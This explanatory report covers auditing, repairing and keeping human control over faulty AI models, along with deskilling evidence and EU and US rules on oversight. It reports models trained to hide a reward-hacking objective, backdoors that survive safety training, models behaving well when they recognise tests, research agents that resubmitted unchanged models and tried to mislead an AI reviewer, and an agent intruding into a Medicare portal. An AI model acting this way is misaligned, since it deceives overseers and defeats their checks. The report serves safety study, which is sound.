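Inspection tools are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. In 2025 Anthropic therefore planted a hidden objective in a model and had four teams look for it. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. As a result, the model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

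*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic credits several independent methods with revealing important facts about the model. One was dictionary learning, which breaks activations into features that people can try to label. Another was to have the model write as someone other than the assistant, for instance by continuing the user's side of the conversation. This can bring out things the model has learned not to reveal in its own replies.

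Access to the training data seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic later explained that the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace this model's odd behaviour back to the data. In 2026 it gave automated auditors the same task without the data. They found the objective less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools, and 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they could also read descriptions of the activations. An outside auditor who cannot see a company's training data would be in a similar position.

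A test on one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training 14 behaviours into a model in four ways each. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a covert preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the model under investigation to continue.

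Tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best of those that only prompted it. One was meant to make the model more honest, but it lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent because the model often reported faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never used it.

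Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest score on these models in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on and 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their own best tool, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

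The add-on exposed 16 of 52 known habits in a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 experiment, compared with 2 without it. It never exposed the objective behind them. A developer who corrected those 16 habits one by one would leave the other 36 in place, along with the objective that produces them.

### Repairs from the quickest to the slowest

People can start repairing a model before they fully understand the fault, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions to reduce flattery. Repairs that take longer generally change more of the model. The times in the table are rough and depend on the model's size and how much the developer has prepared.

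| Repair | Time needed | What it reaches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Conversations that use that prompt | The tendency stays in the weights and reappears wherever the prompt is missing or too weak |
| Add a filter | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained classifier | Requests and answers that pass through it | It misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones |
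| Fine-tune | From half an hour for a small model, plus the search for a method that works | The weights, but mainly for situations like those in the new examples | The fault survives in other situations, or other abilities get worse |
| Edit or unlearn | Perhaps minutes, once somebody knows what to change | One internal pattern or body of knowledge | The change is incomplete or disturbs something related |
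| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Days to months | Everything the model learned after that checkpoint | The fault returns if its cause is still in the data or the scoring |

OpenAI also seems to have tried changing the system prompt to reduce the goblin mentions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that system prompts are usually minimal, so he assumed the model would mention goblins a lot without the change.

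Fine-tuning continues a model's training, usually on a small set of chosen examples. Editing instead changes a particular pattern inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a temporary edit on Opus 4.6, whose activations suggested that it was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They took the description of the relevant activation and changed the rabbit in it to a mouse. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". They were checking their descriptions rather than trying to build the best editing tool, but a shop could not rely on a method like this to stop wrong refunds.

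Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. A developer might use it on private records that should never have been in the training data. Reuel and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem.

For serious faults, Anthropic recommends going back as far in training as necessary, changing whatever seems to have caused the fault, and training again. In tests, unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training reduced the problem without eliminating it. Each time a developer goes back and retrains, it may have to throw away a large part of an expensive training run. This repair friction gives companies a reason to prefer a prompt or a filter even when the fault is in the weights.

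### Handing the search to AI agents

Much of the work of fine-tuning lies in finding a method that works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this search to AI agents. They chose ten faults that public tests can already measure:

- sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty
- making claims that a source does not support
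- social bias and privacy violations
- seeking power, and exploiting a flawed measure of success
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards
- obeying instructions that somebody has hidden in a document

For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

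share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero.

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced almost every fault in simulated conversations of up to five turns. But the agents did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

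Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. For three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, so the agents were measured against a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose the tests, let agents search for methods at about $4 an hour, and then refine the results.

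Another trial was closer to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the unfinished model to 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit, and the unfinished model had already received some training in good behaviour.

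The agents cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, but in 8 cases they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues excluded the attempts they caught, and none of the methods they reported for the faults came from those attempts.

Agents like these could help people repair a fault much faster, but someone has to notice the fault and build a test for it before an agent can search for a repair. They would have been little help with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because OpenAI had no test for flattery when it decided to release the update.

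### Faults that outlast the repair

Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Other research gives reason to doubt that they would. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted in models, which are bad behaviours that appear only on a particular cue, could persist through safety training.

Training can also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their models to behave badly, then trained it not to admit this when asked, so that it would be harder to audit. The models confessed much less often, but each still showed its planted behaviour more often than the original model did. A developer could produce the same result by accident if they treated a model's admission of a fault as the problem and trained the model to stop admitting it.

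Kane and colleagues looked for a way to detect faults that tests miss. They trained small models to behave badly only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of attack, with 100 responses to each, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones.

A little extra training could distinguish models with a hidden bad behaviour from harmless ones. Kane and colleagues trained both kinds on 450 examples of the behaviour, allowing changes to only 5 per cent of the weights. The models with the hidden behaviour picked it up more readily. The difference disappears if training can change too few weights, because neither kind of model learns anything, or if it can change all of them, because both learn the behaviour.

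The same method worked on a fault nobody had planted, Qwen3.6's false claims to have run code. Kane and colleagues divided the amount of bad behaviour after limited training by the amount after full training. When limited training could change 5 per cent of the add-on weights they used, this ratio was 0.64 for the false claims. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in the model.

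Relearning speed could become a useful test of a repair. If a repaired model relearns its old fault much faster than a similar model learns it for the first time, the fault was probably still there in some form. But Kane and colleagues did not try the method on repaired models or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also requires people to know which fault to look for.

A fault can also return in the next model. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Withdrawing the personality had removed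 the setting where the habit was most visible, but not the habit's other sources. OpenAI also removed the faulty scoring signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Such a filter needs care because some uses of these words are legitimate, as most mentions of frogs were.

### How to test a repair

Passing a test that the developer used during the repair is poor evidence that the fault is gone, because the repair may work only for that test. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked to improve results on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Developers therefore need to hold back some tests until the repair is finished.

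A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in descriptions of Claude's activations. The signs appeared 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion. They appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test, but in less than 1 per cent of the real conversations Anthropic examined. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, reports that models score as safer when their training data describes how evaluations work.

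The digest also reports that replaying real conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately. A shop could test its repaired refund assistant this way by running it on last month's requests, with payments switched off, and comparing its decisions with ones clerks have checked.

Repeated attempts at repair make a passing result less convincing. Anthropic warns that each round of testing and retraining can favour faults that the tests miss. Suppose a test passes every sound model and catches 90 per cent of faulty ones. If half of all repair attempts succeed, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will still be faulty. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the figure is 47 per cent, because more of the models tested are faulty. A developer whose first nine attempts failed should be suspicious when the tenth passes. A second test that independently catches 90 per cent of the remaining faulty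 models would reduce the 47 per cent to about 8 per cent, but one that misses the same faults as the first would not reduce it.

The developer also has to check that the repair broke nothing else. Software engineers do this with regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change. OpenAI used them to confirm that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Because repairing one fault can make another worse, Chen and colleagues, in their trial on Opus 4.8, rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested.

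The check on general abilities was more lenient. A method failed only if the range of error around the repaired model's test score lay entirely below the range around the original model's. On a test of 500 questions where the original model gets 70 per cent right, each range would extend about 4 points either way, so the repaired model could lose 8 points and still pass. The check covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a refund assistant could pass even if the repair had made it worse at reading receipts.

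No set of tests covers everything customers will ask, so a repaired model needs the same staged release as any other new version. The developer should also keep monitoring for the old fault.

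## Whether people can still take over

When a repair fails or takes weeks, people need a manual fallback, such as clerks who process refunds themselves. But if an AI assistant has handled every refund for two years, the clerks who knew the returns policy may have left, and the rest may be out of practice.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why this tends to happen. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that proved too hard to automate. These include the rare and difficult cases, and automation removes the everyday work that used to prepare operators for them. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have had less practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where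 managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Three different things can decay:

- skill, the ability to do the task well. A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.
- attention, which people need in order to notice that something is wrong.
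- understanding of how the system works and what it is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

A clerk who can still process refunds perfectly may overlook a wrong one after approving 200 correct ones, or may not know why the assistant treats sale items differently.

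### Skill: colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence that using AI can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors involved found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

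Something other than AI may have caused the drop. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and it covers two short periods in one country, so the season or the mix of patients may have mattered. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that the known differences in patients and procedures between the two groups should have raised the detection rate, which makes the mix of patients a less likely explanation. But the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

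A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
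| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a drop of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

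The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI permanently than for one whose system suddenly fails, because the second hospital's doctors would have been using AI the day before, like the Polish doctors.

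### Understanding: programmers who learn with an assistant

People who start work after automation may never build the understanding their predecessors had. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose knowledge later generations could not be expected to have. She thought classroom teaching would not provide this knowledge, because people develop it by using it and seeing what happens.

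Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a similar idea in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment connected with Anthropic. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI chat assistant. The programmers had 35 minutes for two small tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

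The gap between programmers with and without the assistant was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill people need most when they take over from a faulty system. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished the second task, whereas 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

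Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
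| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. They also took the quiz immediately after the tasks. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn less from a task when they complete it with AI, but it does not show that experienced engineers forget systems they already know.

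### Attention: too little to see, or too much

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

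In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Brown's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (2026) recounts that the software detected the woman but repeatedly misclassified her, and did not alert the safety driver, who was watching a video. Williams and Yampolskiy's attention indicator measures how much an operator monitors a system. It would be misleading here if it counted only the hours the driver spent in the seat.

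Giving people too much to check can be as bad as giving them too little, because people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them properly. This is called approval fatigue. Programmers are especially exposed because a colleague normally reviews each change to a program before it takes effect, and AI now writes changes very quickly. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 reviewers, 77.8 per cent said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra work could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

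Those are people's own impressions, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The records cover 802 developers and about 196,000 changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
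| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1 times but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

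If the shares apply to the whole increase in volume, the number of changes with human comments rose by about two thirds (0.21 × 3.1 = 0.65, compared with 0.39), so reviewers as a group were doing at least as much as before. But the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 = 0.99, compared with 0.11).

The share of the company's changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if tired reviewers had been letting bad code through. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

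These results are evidence against a simple decline in quality, though He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse. Their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. Teams also reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the reversal rate could stay low because reviewers are less attentive. Even if the code is as good as before, teammates have read a smaller share of it, so fewer people can step in when it breaks.

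Other organisations show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent before AI agents were in use, and it then fell below 30 per cent.

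Adding an AI reviewer may not save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that a measure of maintainers' workload rose by about 14 per cent after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, possibly because people contributed more changes once the tool was available.

### The Ukrainian power grid in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine used the companies' control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room.

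The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and two months later the companies were still running with reduced automation.

The manual fallback worked because it did not depend on anything the attackers had damaged. The breakers had manual controls, and the companies had enough people who knew where to go and what to do. The crews could also restore the supply without first finding out how the attackers had got in.

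A more automated grid might have recovered more slowly. Suppose a company has to visit 30 substations and each visit takes a crew an hour, including travel. Ten crews would finish in three hours. A company that had cut its staff to three crews because remote control usually makes visits unnecessary would need ten hours, or longer if the crews had never closed a breaker by hand. Some newer equipment may not have manual controls.

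However, automation can restore power faster after an ordinary fault, such as a fallen line, by rerouting the supply within seconds. The companies in Ukraine were also lucky that the immediate problem was easy to see and reverse. Crews would have needed far longer if the attackers had destroyed transformers. The case supports keeping the staff and equipment for manual work alongside automation.

### Proving that a chemical plant can run without AI

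Many organisations give a person authority over their AI systems without checking what that person could do in an emergency. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 using AI agents let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only 4 of the 25 had tested how they would handle an AI incident. Eleven reported gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done.

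One proposal is that chemical plants should prove their staff can keep them running safely for 72 hours without AI. This goes beyond shutting a plant down, which separate safety systems can still do if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In most such plants, AI is an extra layer on top of ordinary control systems. It may suggest temperatures and pressures, sort alarms or predict when equipment will fail. In 2022, however, an AI system directly controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

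A drill would switch off the AI layer and test several things:

- whether operators recognise the signs that they should stop trusting the AI, such as faulty sensor data or settings that swing back and forth
- whether the person on duty knows that they may switch it off without asking a distant AI team
- how long the crew takes to bring the plant under stable manual control, against a target of perhaps 30 minutes
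- whether the crew can then keep the plant within its safety and quality limits for three days
- whether staff can check the AI before they give it control again, for instance by first letting it make suggestions that they compare with their own decisions

A drill to test whether people can take over from an AI has to remove the AI, not just ask people to ignore it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

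There is little evidence on how often plants should hold such drills. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Short exercises could maintain skill, while a full drill once a year could reveal missing staff, outdated instructions and tools that need the AI. A three-day drill may involve only some of the plant's crews, so later drills would need to include the others.

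Even regular drills would provide only weak statistical evidence that people can still take over. If a plant passes ten yearly drills in a row, its managers can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of failing the next one is below about 26 per cent, and many of the staff will have changed by then. A failed drill is more informative because it shows what to fix.

The cost of practising running a plant without its AI depends on how much the AI contributes. Suppose the AI earns the plant an extra $10,000 a day and the drill takes $20,000 of extra staff time. A three-day drill then costs $50,000. If the plant has a 5 per cent chance each year of suddenly losing its AI, and practice would prevent three days of downtime costing $500,000 a day, the drill saves an average of 0.05 × 3 × $500,000 = $75,000 a year. If the chance is 2 per cent, the drill saves only $30,000 a year and is not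 worth the money on these grounds alone.

A drill on a live plant can also cause an accident, so staff could begin on a simulator and then switch off the AI in one unit at a time, with experienced operators standing by. But simulator designers can only program faults they have thought of. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

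The 72-hour standard may be unnecessary for some plants. Bainbridge thought a system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. A plant that can stop safely until its AI is repaired loses money, but it does not need to run by hand for three days. The standard makes more sense for a hospital or a water company, which can't close while the AI is being repaired. Failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, however often the staff practise.

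Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. This spending is hard to defend in a budget because the failures it prepares for are rare.

### When AI help adds to human ability

AI can also help people take over. It can search thousands of log entries to find where a fault began, explain unfamiliar code to an engineer, or look for repairs, as the automated research agents did with faulty models. With these tools, a person may well diagnose a failure faster than an expert could have ten years ago.

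Early research on pilots suggests when people can still take over. In one study Bainbridge describes, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were difficult, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They planned more when something went wrong with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot did the flying while they thought about the fault. In another study, computer advice made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

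Studies of learning suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more, while how often they asked for help made no clear difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, distinguishes AI that complements practice from AI that replaces it, and warns that people's work with AI can look the same in both cases. Neither study proves that effort was the cause, since more motivated people may both try harder and learn faster.

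AI help therefore adds to people's ability when it frees them from other work to think about the fault, or gives them evidence they can check. If they simply accept its answers, it replaces their ability, because they skip the thinking they would need if the help were missing or wrong. The help must also be available during the failure, and a diagnostic assistant that runs on the same cloud service as the broken system may go down with it. An agent that caused the damage may also misjudge the damage, as Replit's agent did.

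An organisation can find out whether its staff are losing skills by measuring how well they work with and without the AI. Suppose a group of doctors found growths in 28 of every 100 patients before they had AI, and now find them in 32 with it but only 22 without it. On average, patients are better off if the AI is available more than 60 per cent of the time, because at 60 per cent the doctors would find growths in 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 22 = 28 of every 100 patients, the same as before. So some loss of skill can be acceptable if the tool is reliable. But the average is a poor guide if outages come at the worst times, for example during an attack that also disables other hospital systems.

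The refund shop could measure this and give its clerks practice at the same time. If it receives 1,000 refund requests a day, it could pick 50 at random and have clerks decide them before seeing the assistant's answer. At five minutes each, this would take about four hours of work a day. When a clerk and the assistant disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake, so the comparison could also help the shop notice a faulty update.

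## What laws, standards and company policies require

Few laws cover a system like the refund shop's assistant, so the shop would have to choose to give its clerks this practice. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on correcting AI systems, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. A refund assistant would normally fall outside this group, as would the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Even for high-risk systems, the main duties do not begin until December 2027.

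The Act has fairly detailed rules on noticing and stopping a failure, looser rules on repair, and very little on restoring what a failure damaged. American state laws on the most powerful models mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Noticing and diagnosing

*Article 12* of the Act (reproduced with its new dates at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Article 12 has no such list for other high-risk systems, so a hiring system might log every ranking but not the stored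 notes behind it.

Somebody also has to read the records, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails show. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. It sets no time limit for detecting anomalies. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act takes the effectiveness of human oversight for granted and leaves standards bodies to define the term. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

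A company that learns of a serious failure may have to report it within a fixed time. *Article 73* sets the European deadlines. California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power, and Counsel Stack reproduces its deadlines. New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date.

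| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 days if somebody died; 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Little effect until the high-risk rules begin |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
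| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI did not discover until August that its agent had intruded into the Australian Medicare portal in June, and no reporting deadline would have made it look sooner. The reports also go to public authorities, so the organisation whose systems an agent has entered may not be told.

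SB 53 may not have covered that intrusion. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), but they apply to few companies. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and only OpenAI was large enough to have the full set of duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies may have qualified since. California's first annual report to its legislature on incidents reported under the law is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so there is little public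 evidence yet of what the reporting achieves.

The European rules on diagnosis go further than the American ones. A provider that learns of a risk from its high-risk system must immediately investigate the causes with whoever reported it. While investigating a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence but slows repairs somewhat. The delay should be small if the provider saves a copy of the faulty version, and the rule does not appear to prevent anyone from switching the system off. A provider can also send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

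Whether harm can be reversed can affect whether a company has to report it. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure covers only irreversible disruption, and the law firm Freshfields reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, companies would also consider reversibility when judging environmental damage. This keeps minor faults out of the reports. But a provider may not know within two days whether engineers can restore a damaged power station, and other companies may most need to hear about accidents that people only narrowly managed to reverse.

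### Stopping

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is clearest about stopping a system. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to ignore or override its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because stopping an agent halfway through an operation can do damage. However, providers have to make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't require drills.

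The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly asks organisations, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. O'Brien and colleagues single out this wording as useful to developers. Superseding a refund assistant would mean giving its work to clerks or an older version. Disengaging it could mean cutting its connection to the payment system, and deactivating it would mean switching it off.

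NIST also asks organisations to assign responsibility for these measures and make sure staff understand it. That would fill the gap Carlucci and colleagues found in AI developers' public documents, which do not name who may order a pause. Separately, NIST asks for procedures to retire systems safely. But the framework is voluntary, so NIST does not penalise companies that ignore it.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of a later bill, SB 53, only asked developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down and did not oblige them to keep that ability.

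The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about harm across the EU. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This process is likely to be slower than the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline on the day it arrived, but it gives the company more chance to correct a mistaken concern.

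### Restoring and repairing

The European rules are weakest on restoring what a failure has damaged. Article 14 lets an overseer reverse an output, so a recruiter could change a wrong rejection into an interview. But if a faulty version has rejected 2,000 applicants over three months, the articles on oversight and correction don't require the employer to find and reconsider the others.

People who are harmed mostly have to rely on other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but not for missing out on a job.

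Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the companies that sell or use it. The provider can choose among these responses, which is sensible because a quick correction may do less harm than a withdrawal. Article 20 does not require anyone to check that the correction worked, although the system must still meet the Act's other requirements afterwards.

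*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the EU's AI Office impose daily payments on companies it supervises until they make a correction it has ordered. Each daily payment can be up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day of delay.

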